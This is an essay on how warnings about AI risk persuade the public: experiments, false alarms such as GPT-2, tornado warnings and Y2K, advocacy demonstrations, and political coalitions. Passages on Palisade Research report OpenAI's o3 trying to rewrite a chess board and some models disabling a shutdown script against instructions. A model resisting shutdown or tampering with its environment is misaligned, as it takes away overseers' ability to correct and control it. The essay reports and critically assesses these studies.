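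Psychologists have also studied speakers who argue against their own interest, though not about AI. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he wanted the justice system to have less power, but when he wanted it to have more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. An AI executive who calls for a slowdown might gain credibility in the same way, but only if listeners think a slowdown would hurt him. Listeners who believe that fear raises the company's share price will think he is serving his own interest. By the same costly-signal argument, an employee who gives up shares should be more convincing than the executive. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on warnings about AI.

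Surveys show that Americans distrust reassurances from people with an interest in AI. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), only 26 percent trusted leaders in government and technology who say AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 67 percent distrusted them. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises the wider survey for asking leading questions and testing Democratic campaign messages. The question about job losses was fairly plain, but the survey didn't test the same reassurance from an independent economist, so people may have doubted the claim more than the speaker.

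The outlet that carries a warning may matter too. In a follow-up to Georgiadis's work, *AI x risk in the news* reports that an item from the Economist raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, and suggests that trusted sources are more effective. But the items also differed in content. Separating the effect of the Economist's reputation from that of its arguments would require an experiment that put the same text under different mastheads.

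### Demonstrations compared with arguments

The best evidence on whether an incident persuades people better than an argument comes from Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of the breach, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

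This result supports the case for demonstrations, but Engagious changed the speaker and the type of evidence at the same time. Conservatives may have disliked the executives, or they may have wanted a concrete example regardless of who gave it. Engagious also made other changes to the August script, such as adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. The consultancy does not report how many people took part, and it had no control group. The breach was also a real event that an outside company had reported, so a staged laboratory test might have impressed these groups less.

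*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) came closer to testing a capability demonstration. Participants rated texts from political debates and gave their views on AI. They then learned that an AI had written texts they had just rated, and answered the same questions again. Those who changed their answers tended to see more need for regulation, but also to view the use of AI in debates more favorably. The demonstration seems to have both impressed and worried them. This trend describes only the people who changed their answers, and without a control group it isn't clear how many would have done so just from being asked twice.

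### How long the effects last

The experiments measured opinions within minutes or, at Harvard, within about an hour. Field says the survey didn't test whether changes of opinion lasted. Georgiadis didn't measure duration either, but pointed to earlier research on other topics in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held for AI, the 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points.

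These experiments could overstate what a warning does, because someone who reads one in an experiment then goes home to an ordinary news feed, where other people may call the warning marketing. They could also understate it, because real audiences hear warnings repeatedly, and Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up over months.

Quinnipiac's polls don't help much, because their samples were too small to detect even a lasting change of a few points among people who followed the news closely.

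It would be fairly easy to test whether the concern lasts. Hoes and Gilardi were able to identify earlier participants and exclude them from later experiments, so researchers using the same recruitment service could invite people back a month later and ask them again. Until someone does, there is good evidence that a warning can raise concern briefly, but almost none on whether that concern lasts until people vote.

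## Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

If people remember that a predicted danger never came, they may ignore the next warning. In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus similarly fears that nobody will listen when human-level AI does arrive, because people announced too early that it was close.

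Warnings about AI are often harder to judge than those in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", where the villagers can see that there is no wolf and know which boy shouted. A false alarm about AI weakens later warnings only if it was specific enough to be proved wrong, and if people notice that it was wrong and hold this against the next person who gives a warning. The last step is the least certain, since the next warning may come from someone else.

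### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Critics' favourite example of a false alarm about AI is GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed in. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company's staff, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake posts on social media and spam.

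OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was fairly modest. The model produced reasonable passages about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build a similar model, so withholding this one would mainly allow time for discussion.

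The phrase "too dangerous" appeared in press coverage but not in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The day after the announcement, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed that judgement to OpenAI. *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (Robitzski, 2019) did much the same. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* later described the media reaction as overblown, but noted that other people objected to OpenAI's self-promotion. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that most academic language researchers had reacted badly, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract publicity.

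OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. MIT Technology Review put it at 8 percent of the full model's size. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, misuse of the August version could still have changed the plan to release the full model. OpenAI released that model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

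By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. But in a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version released in August, so withholding the full model any longer would have offered little extra protection.

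OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. It had no way to watch what people did with GPT-2, which anyone could run on their own computer. It could see much more of what people did with the next model, GPT-3, because customers used it through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3. Staff had worried most about political disinformation, but they also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had correctly predicted that people would abuse language models, and spam was on its 2019 list, but it had partly misjudged what form the abuse would take.

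### Whether "we are not sure" counts as a false alarm

In April 2026 The Straits Times cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model, recalling that OpenAI had eventually released GPT-2 and "nothing happened". Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the warning an old routine after Anthropic put the model on sale with added safeguards. The comparison with GPT-2 has some basis, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic. But the Mythos warning came with evidence of real software flaws, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out.

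A false alarm predicts harm that does not then occur. The GPT-2 warning was a false alarm as the press reported it, but not as OpenAI made it. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that the model could cause harm and that waiting to release it might be sensible. It didn't predict that harm would occur, so the absence of harm doesn't show that the warning was wrong or the caution unreasonable.

The weakness of this defence is that people learn very little from a warning that can't be proved wrong. A company could say it was "not sure" about every product it makes. A better test is whether the precaution did more good than harm. OpenAI's delay probably prevented little, since other groups had released larger models by November, but it was at worst a minor mistake, because it only held up some researchers for nine months.

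People who only saw the headlines had no reason to make these distinctions. If they lost confidence in OpenAI because a "too dangerous" model turned out to be harmless, the company's careful wording would not have helped. A cautious announcement can therefore hurt credibility as much as a reckless one.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a good place to check whether false alarms make people stop listening, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are followed by no tornado in the warned area during the warning period.

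The evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), who found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas differ) higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Deaths and injuries are better evidence than people's memories of how they responded to warnings. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may have differed in ways they couldn't measure.

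Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, completed 804 telephone interviews with households between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. Based on the reported figures, a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action.

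People hardly seemed aware of the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of the areas had false alarm rates above 50 percent. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. False alarms that residents hadn't noticed probably didn't discourage them from acting, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Only 11 percent of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part, and most had just been through a real tornado, which may have made warnings seem more accurate than usual.

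*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people there said they had taken action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and take more precautions. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess future warnings.

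The disagreement with Trainor and colleagues is probably not just chance. Based on the surveys' figures, the odds probably fell by no more than about 6 percent for the same ten-point difference, well below the 18 percent in the earlier study. But Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, and nearly a third of their participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. People there may have been so used to false alarms that a few more made no difference. According to the review by Trainor and colleagues, research on hurricanes and floods has also mostly found little or no cry-wolf effect.

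### How far weather warnings resemble AI warnings

People in tornado-prone parts of the country hear several tornado warnings a year, so they have many chances to learn how reliable the warnings are. Most AI warnings have no date by which they are clearly proven wrong, so any cry-wolf effect should be weaker for AI.

Acting on a warning about AI is also much harder than acting on a tornado warning. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour and mostly protects the person who does it. Slowing down AI would require governments to restrict a huge industry. The companies that lost money would have good reason to remind everyone of past false alarms, whereas no lobby benefits much from pointing out that a tornado warning was wrong.

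Trust is another reason to expect people to be less patient with AI companies than with weather forecasters. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. When asked to define a false alarm, about 41 percent of people described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and a few talked about being lied to. Forecasters have little to gain from a false warning, but someone who already thinks that AI companies use fear as advertising is more likely to take a failed prediction as a lie.

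American polls show little sign of a strong cry-wolf effect so far. Concern about AI rose between 2025 and 2026, after years of warnings about extinction. Officials also took Mythos seriously within days, despite the earlier alarm over GPT-2. But real incidents could have raised public concern by more than the earlier warnings lowered it.

### Why a good alarm can usually be wrong

A test for dangerous AI models can give more false alarms than correct ones when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2 percent of new models are seriously dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 safe ones. About 84 percent of its 116 alarms would be false.

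The test is still very useful. An alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2 percent to about 16 percent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2 percent. Alarms given at random would be wrong 98 percent of the time.

A developer could reduce false alarms with a stricter test that catches only half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If responding to an alarm costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of damage when the danger is real, each false alarm wastes $1 million and each missed danger allows $20 million of preventable damage.

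| | Original test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 84% | About 50% |
| Cost of responding | $116 million | About $20 million |
| Damage prevented | $360 million | $200 million |
| Net benefit | $244 million | About $180 million |

The original test is better even though it gives about ten times as many false alarms, so a high false-alarm rate alone doesn't show bad judgement. Critics also need to know how many real dangers the test caught and missed, and what the precautions cost. If preventing a disaster saved only $5 million, responding to every alarm from the original test would lose money.

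The table assumes that developers respond to every alarm. If the false alarms led them to ignore more than about a quarter of the original test's alarms, the stricter test would be better, so it matters whether the cry-wolf effect is real. Lim and colleagues found little sign of it and advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives simply by becoming quicker or slower to warn.

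The numbers in the AI example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Advocates can't defend a record of mostly false alarms just by pointing out that dangers are rare, because a careless person's warnings would also be mostly false.

### The year-2000 problem

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm when people act on it and prevent the harm. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, hospitals and power grids could fail, and some people expected planes to fall out of the sky. Programmers had been repairing software for years by the time the public became alarmed, and governments spent billions. The United States and Russia cooperated to stop faults in their early-warning systems from starting an accidental nuclear war. When 1 January 2000 passed with only minor problems, many people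 decided it had all been a panic.

The Y2K fault was real, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail. The damage it would have done is harder to estimate. Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States but also had few problems, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, although both countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. The warnings about the fault were probably justified, but those predicting the end of civilisation were probably exaggerated.

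When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can claim they prevented it. The best check is to look at what happened when others took no precautions. Other groups released models larger than GPT-2 without obvious harm, which counts against any claim that OpenAI prevented a disaster by delaying GPT-2. The effect of a worldwide slowdown in AI development would be much harder to check, because nobody would see what would have happened without one. If governments restrict AI and nothing terrible follows, people will disagree about whether the restrictions worked or were never needed.

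The year-2000 problem was manageable because programmers knew how to fix the software and exactly when they had to finish. AI researchers have no agreed method for keeping very capable systems under control, and they can only guess when they will need one.

### The debate over dated forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, by 2027. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, has the same year in its title. Anthropic said it expected systems amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027. These dates had not passed by December 2026, and AI's progress in mathematics had made them look less far-fetched, but the forecasts could still be wrong.

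Safety advocates disagree about how much a wrong prediction would matter. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is a post addressed to the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work. One reply to it accepted that people who overestimated how close AGI was would lose some credibility, but still defended preparing for AGI. It argued that even if 76 percent of experts think current methods are unlikely to produce AGI, many of them may give it a 10 percent chance, which is enough to justify precautions. But if advocates gave fifty separate warnings, each correctly judged to have a 10 percent chance of coming true, about 45 would look like false alarms.

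AI safety advocates seem to have fewer failed predictions than their critics claim. Around the start of 2025, a writer sympathetic to AI safety publicly asked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and nobody supplied one that met the writer's standard. However, fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably already agreed with the writer. Geoffrey Hinton, whom critics had accused of crying wolf, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

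The search did find less direct mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it said could threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. The class included models no more powerful than some that companies had already released without disaster. Critics can easily present a proposal for regulation as a prediction, even though it isn't one.

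Eliezer Yudkowsky has avoided missed deadlines by repeatedly refusing to say when he expects catastrophe, but this exposes him to the complaint that nothing could prove him wrong. A forecast that gives probabilities for a range of dates is harder to dismiss on either ground, although reporters may repeat only the earliest date.

In the first post of her new Substack, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner offers a way to rely less on any one date. In 2016, one writer needed 8,500 words to argue that there was more than a 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Forecasts have since shortened so much that even people who expect slow progress often expect advanced AI fairly soon. Advocates can therefore argue for preparing now without claiming that AGI will arrive in 2027. Their warning would still be right if AGI arrived in 2031, four years later than a 2027 forecast.

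Some advocates think too much caution is the greater risk. In the discussion that followed the search for failed predictions, one argued that hedged language doesn't prompt urgent political action, and that overconfidence mainly damages credibility with technical experts. Another put the chance of catastrophe at about 90 percent and was willing to look foolish if humanity survived. Confidence may well help a campaign in the short term. But experts advise politicians and talk to reporters, so losing their respect could eventually reduce public support too.

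No direct evidence shows how much a missed AI forecast damages later warnings, but events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that any damage need not last. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Garrison Lovely introduced interviews with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other worried experts for MIT Technology Review's "Hype Correction" series, and wrote that it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer". Within a year, members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligence. Politicians may care more about an incident that confirms part of a warning than about a predicted date that turned out to be wrong.

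A record of extinction warnings would be misleading, because nobody would survive to record one that came true. Every warning that people can look back on will seem to have failed, whether the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 90 percent. Smaller predictions by the same people, such as that AI agents will break into other companies' computers, are a fairer test because people can check them whether they prove right or wrong.

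## How safety advocates use demonstrations and public anger

Several non-profits show lawmakers what AI can already do, so lawmakers don't have to rely on forecasts. Palisade Research, an American group that studies the risk of losing control of AI agents, ran the chess experiment in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board. It also found that some models disabled a script meant to shut them down, even after researchers told them not to. The group has briefed dozens of policymakers. Representative Scott Perry cited its work in a House hearing and said AI "has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code.

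Palisade Research lists the hearing among its successes in an appeal for donations, but Perry's summary overstates what the experiments showed. The models were trying to finish tasks that researchers had given them, so they weren't clearly pursuing goals of their own. The group also acknowledges in the appeal that such research mostly produces "existence proofs", from which it is hard to learn when or why a model misbehaves.

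CivAI, founded in 2023, has given more than 100 briefings using live software, on topics from deepfakes to biological risks. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session in Sacramento where the founders showed legislative staff how AI could help someone commit fraud or spread disinformation, and quotes one reaction calling it "a wake-up call". CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Users can confirm for themselves that a program will fake a voice, which is more than viewers of the 1984 train crash could check, but they can't confirm how often criminals do this. A faked voice is also weak evidence that AI will escape human control.

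Other groups take the same approach with different audiences. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes an event where researchers from 14 universities let congressional staff try tools that designed new viruses and misreported where drones were. AI Digest's explainers and AI Village are open to anyone online.

People who make AI demonstrations mostly report how much attention they get. Palisade's videos, for example, had 800,000 views on Instagram in just over a month. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* offers a better measure. García Martínez, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Politicians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so García Martínez counted how many publicly supported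 ControlAI's campaign. One in three supported it, and the campaign describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems.

People had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would ever support such strong wording, but two dozen did, which proved them wrong. That support is weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind, because there was no comparison group and lawmakers who were already worried may have been more likely to accept a meeting. But García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, so most of them probably didn't have firm views beforehand.

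### Preparing for the next scare

After Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its users in 2023, Seth Herd's *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argued that safety advocates should decide in advance what to say about frightening incidents. Herd had noticed that the Bing scare made some sceptics more worried about AI, including Gary Marcus, who was still no more impressed by language models than before.

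Herd mainly feared a repeat of the American climate debate, in which half of the public grew more sceptical as the scientific evidence strengthened. He blamed people's tendency to share the beliefs of those around them. He thought there was still time to avoid this with AI, because most people didn't hold strong views and the two parties hadn't yet taken sides. He called his conclusions "very vague and tentative", which is fair, since they rest on a few cases and his knowledge of research on bias.

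By the time of the Hugging Face breach, several groups had done much of this preparation. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its partners published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include unions, faith groups, ControlAI, CivAI and the campaign group PauseAI. According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration's principles fall under five themes, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrations of power. The separate Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and plans campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action". Such proof would be valuable, but in the message test described earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues only asked people to predict what would move them.

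A new group called Humans First held nine town halls in March 2026, beginning in Florida. A reporter for Spitfire News who attended one in New York met a man who had come because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reporter herself had become more suspicious that predictions of doom help the industry after seeing a Washington train carriage covered in advertisements for the book.

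### Whether capability demonstrations speed up the race

The same demonstration may frighten a senator and excite an investor. In a hacking contest that Palisade Research ran with the training company Hack The Box, AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the best human teams. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat 93 percent of the human competitors. A salesman could use either result to promote AI.

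García Martínez sometimes hears from parliamentarians that chief executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. The recommended answer is to point to the independent scientists and departing employees who give the same warnings. But the warnings could still attract investors even when the people giving them are sincere.

A demonstration can speed up the AI race only if it teaches someone something new. Labs test their own models and, Axios notes, work with them weeks before the public sees them, so a small charity is unlikely to surprise OpenAI about its own product. But investors are easier to surprise. Palisade says simple agents did far better in its early hacking tests than previous estimates had suggested, and news like that could attract money.

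The evidence on whether AI companies gain from frightening people is indirect. Dario Amodei's warnings didn't stop investors from funding Anthropic, and the experiment on AI-written political debate suggests that a demonstration can impress people as well as worry them. But Axios described the labs in September as being "in full panic" about public opinion, and they would presumably have been calmer if they gained a lot from frightening people.

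Governments may be a bigger worry than investors. An official who learns that AI can break into computer networks might decide to slow it down, or to make sure America has it first. After the labs' leaders called for a slowdown, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Both men seem to accept that AI is powerful, so more proof of its power could strengthen their case against a slowdown.

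Misalignment demonstrations are less likely to have this effect, because a system that ignores orders is of little use to whoever builds it first. An official could still assume his own country's labs will be more careful. Advocates worried about a race should therefore be wary of showing capability alone. They can also show it privately, though this does nothing to inform voters. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) describes an hour-long session planned for senators with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

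### The Pro-Human Assembly

Most people who are angry about AI are angry about something other than extinction, and safety advocates disagree about whether to join them. The Future of Life Institute joined them on 15 September 2026, when it hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. The assembly took place a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, but planning must have begun earlier, because nobody could have assembled its list of speakers in a week.

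The speakers included Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the nationalist broadcaster who once advised Trump. The National's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to join AI event in Washington* (2026) also lists the Archbishop of San Francisco, two Hollywood actors, and the leaders of unions for teachers and actors and of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots attended too.

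These allies bring members, money and audiences that safety groups lack. Bannon reaches conservatives who would never listen to Sanders. In Semafor's *MAGA commentator Steve Bannon predicts Republicans will hold the US House*, he ranks AI "right next to immigration" among populist conservatives' concerns, mainly because of children and jobs. In polls, few voters give AI such a high priority, so he may be describing his own listeners. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the Assembly, but so much else had happened that week that the event can't have influenced her much.

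The alliance makes it harder to agree on what to ask for. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes two members of Congress from neighbouring Texas districts. Greg Casar, a Democrat, wanted to ban AI that is too powerful to control, while Chip Roy, a Republican, spoke about unemployment and the dignity of work. A law that protected jobs might do nothing about uncontrollable AI. Meanwhile, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity prices caused by data centres. Such a bill is much easier to pass than a pause, and it could satisfy some angry voters before Congress addresses AI safety.

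Sanders and Bannon also wanted different remedies. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted Trump to act by executive order and to cut China off from American chips. A negotiator might use the chips as leverage for a treaty, but people who want to beat China will eventually disagree with those who want a deal with it.

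Accuracy can also suffer, because politicians simplify and a safety group that depends on them has a reason not to correct them. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors of the superintelligence ban say that AI models "can create never-before-seen viruses". Voters would want to know that the AI-designed viruses American researchers announced in 2025 infect only bacteria, and that human scientists had to build them in a laboratory. Similarly, an advocate who thinks a neighbour's complaint about data-centre water use is exaggerated may keep quiet to preserve the friendship.

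Herd's fear of partisanship looks reasonable, though the Assembly probably didn't cause the partisanship, since Trump had already called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". At the Assembly, Sanders blamed both parties for inaction but also called the president's ignorance "truly embarrassing", according to Common Dreams. In a single video, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that AI "should not be a partisan issue" and accused the administration of a corrupt deal with technology investors. Such attacks may be deserved, but they make Bannon's plan harder because it depends on persuading Trump. Republican speakers such as Roy and Senator Marsha Blackburn at least made it harder to dismiss the Assembly as a Democratic rally.

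### Critics who reject the extinction claims

Some of the industry's critics distrust this alliance because they don't believe AI will kill everyone. The Spitfire News reporter shared many of the New York audience's worries about jobs, schools and privacy, but found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* loosely reasoned. She was also uneasy that the Center for AI Safety, which warns about extinction, had incubated Humans First. She cited a Politico report in which critics called groups like the center a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies. The center disputed this.

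Her better argument was about the laws such an alliance would produce. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots. Enforcing it would probably mean checking adults' identities too, and nearly everyone at the town hall had just raised a hand to say that mass surveillance worried them. She also pointed out that Republican officials would enforce many of the laws that left-wing campaigners were helping to pass.

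The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi partly answer critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix, who fear distraction, but they don't address the concern that the alliance will pass a bad law. Critics can also support some of the same measures without believing that AI will cause extinction. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University told The National that governments should require safety tests for hacking, weapons and unintended dangerous actions, and the case for those tests doesn't depend on AI killing everyone.

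### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan less than an hour later at OpenAI's headquarters, where they say he threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. The suspect has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

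Prosecutors and the defence disagree about his motive for the alleged attack. Court filings describe writings that warned of "impending extinction" from AI, and officials say he carried a list of AI executives. His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures and was suffering from acute psychosis. In June, police were also looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). At that point, no court had tested either side's account of his motive.

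Early reports made the motive sound more settled than it was. AP's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026) quoted the federal prosecutor as saying "We will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". The fuller quotation in Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026) makes this conditional on evidence that the suspect meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

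Days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, but police had not named a suspect or a motive when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the case. If opposition to the data centre motivated the shooting, anger about local construction can also lead to violence, and avoiding talk of extinction wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

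Safety groups condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its forum over roughly two years. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Moderators would have had little to act on. Millions of people fear that AI will destroy humanity and almost none attack anyone, so the belief is a very poor predictor of violence. But a message that reaches millions will also reach a few people in crisis, so advocates who describe an emergency should be equally clear about peaceful ways to respond.

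Officials say the suspect wrote that he had to "lead by example" to show he was sincere. But an attack doesn't show that the attacker is right, and it makes it easy for opponents to discredit everyone who shares his concern.

### Advice on talking to the public

Much of the published advice comes from experience and judgement. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) addresses researchers in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, and supports its recommendations with research literature and news stories. Wilson didn't test the recommendations on an audience.

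| Recommendation | Who makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Explain words such as "reason" and "predict", or use plainer ones | Wilson | Judgement, with published examples |
| Keep expectations moderate | Wilson | Judgement, from the history of AI winters |
| After an ethical failure, say what researchers should have done instead | Wilson | Judgement |
| Show respect and don't overstate certainty | Herd | Judgement and personal experience |
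| Name the eminent people who are worried before describing the danger | García Martínez | Experience of 70 briefings |
| Talk about jobs and children before extinction | Trippenbach and colleagues | A survey of which messages people found compelling |
| Describe a real incident | Engagious | Focus groups without a control group |

Some of this advice conflicts with the available evidence. García Martínez shows lawmakers a list of scientists and chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and has watched them take the danger more seriously as they read the names. But the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups responded to the Hugging Face breach, not to the names of executives. British parliamentarians may respect these names more than American conservatives do, or the scientists on the list may be more persuasive than the executives. An advocate who doesn't know the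 audience should probably begin with the breach.

Wilson's advice about vocabulary is sensible, but the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that it may not change how worried people are. Clearer words could still help people understand a system, which is a good enough reason to use them. Wilson also tells researchers to accept it as natural shorthand when ordinary people say that a chatbot "thinks", and then to explain what the system can't do. In 2026, researchers need to update that explanation often.

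Moderating expectations can mislead the public when AI is improving quickly. Herd's version of this advice, to avoid claiming more certainty than you have, works whether progress is fast or slow. He thinks someone who announces that humanity is 99 percent doomed will lose most listeners before explaining the assumptions behind the number.

Wilson hopes to protect public support for research and fears a sudden collapse in funding, whereas someone campaigning for a pause might welcome that collapse. They should still be able to agree about admitting mistakes. Wilson gives the example of an experiment in which researchers secretly used a chatbot to argue with people on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked the university to apologise. Wilson wants researchers to be ready to explain how they could have reached the same goal properly, or why they should never have tried.
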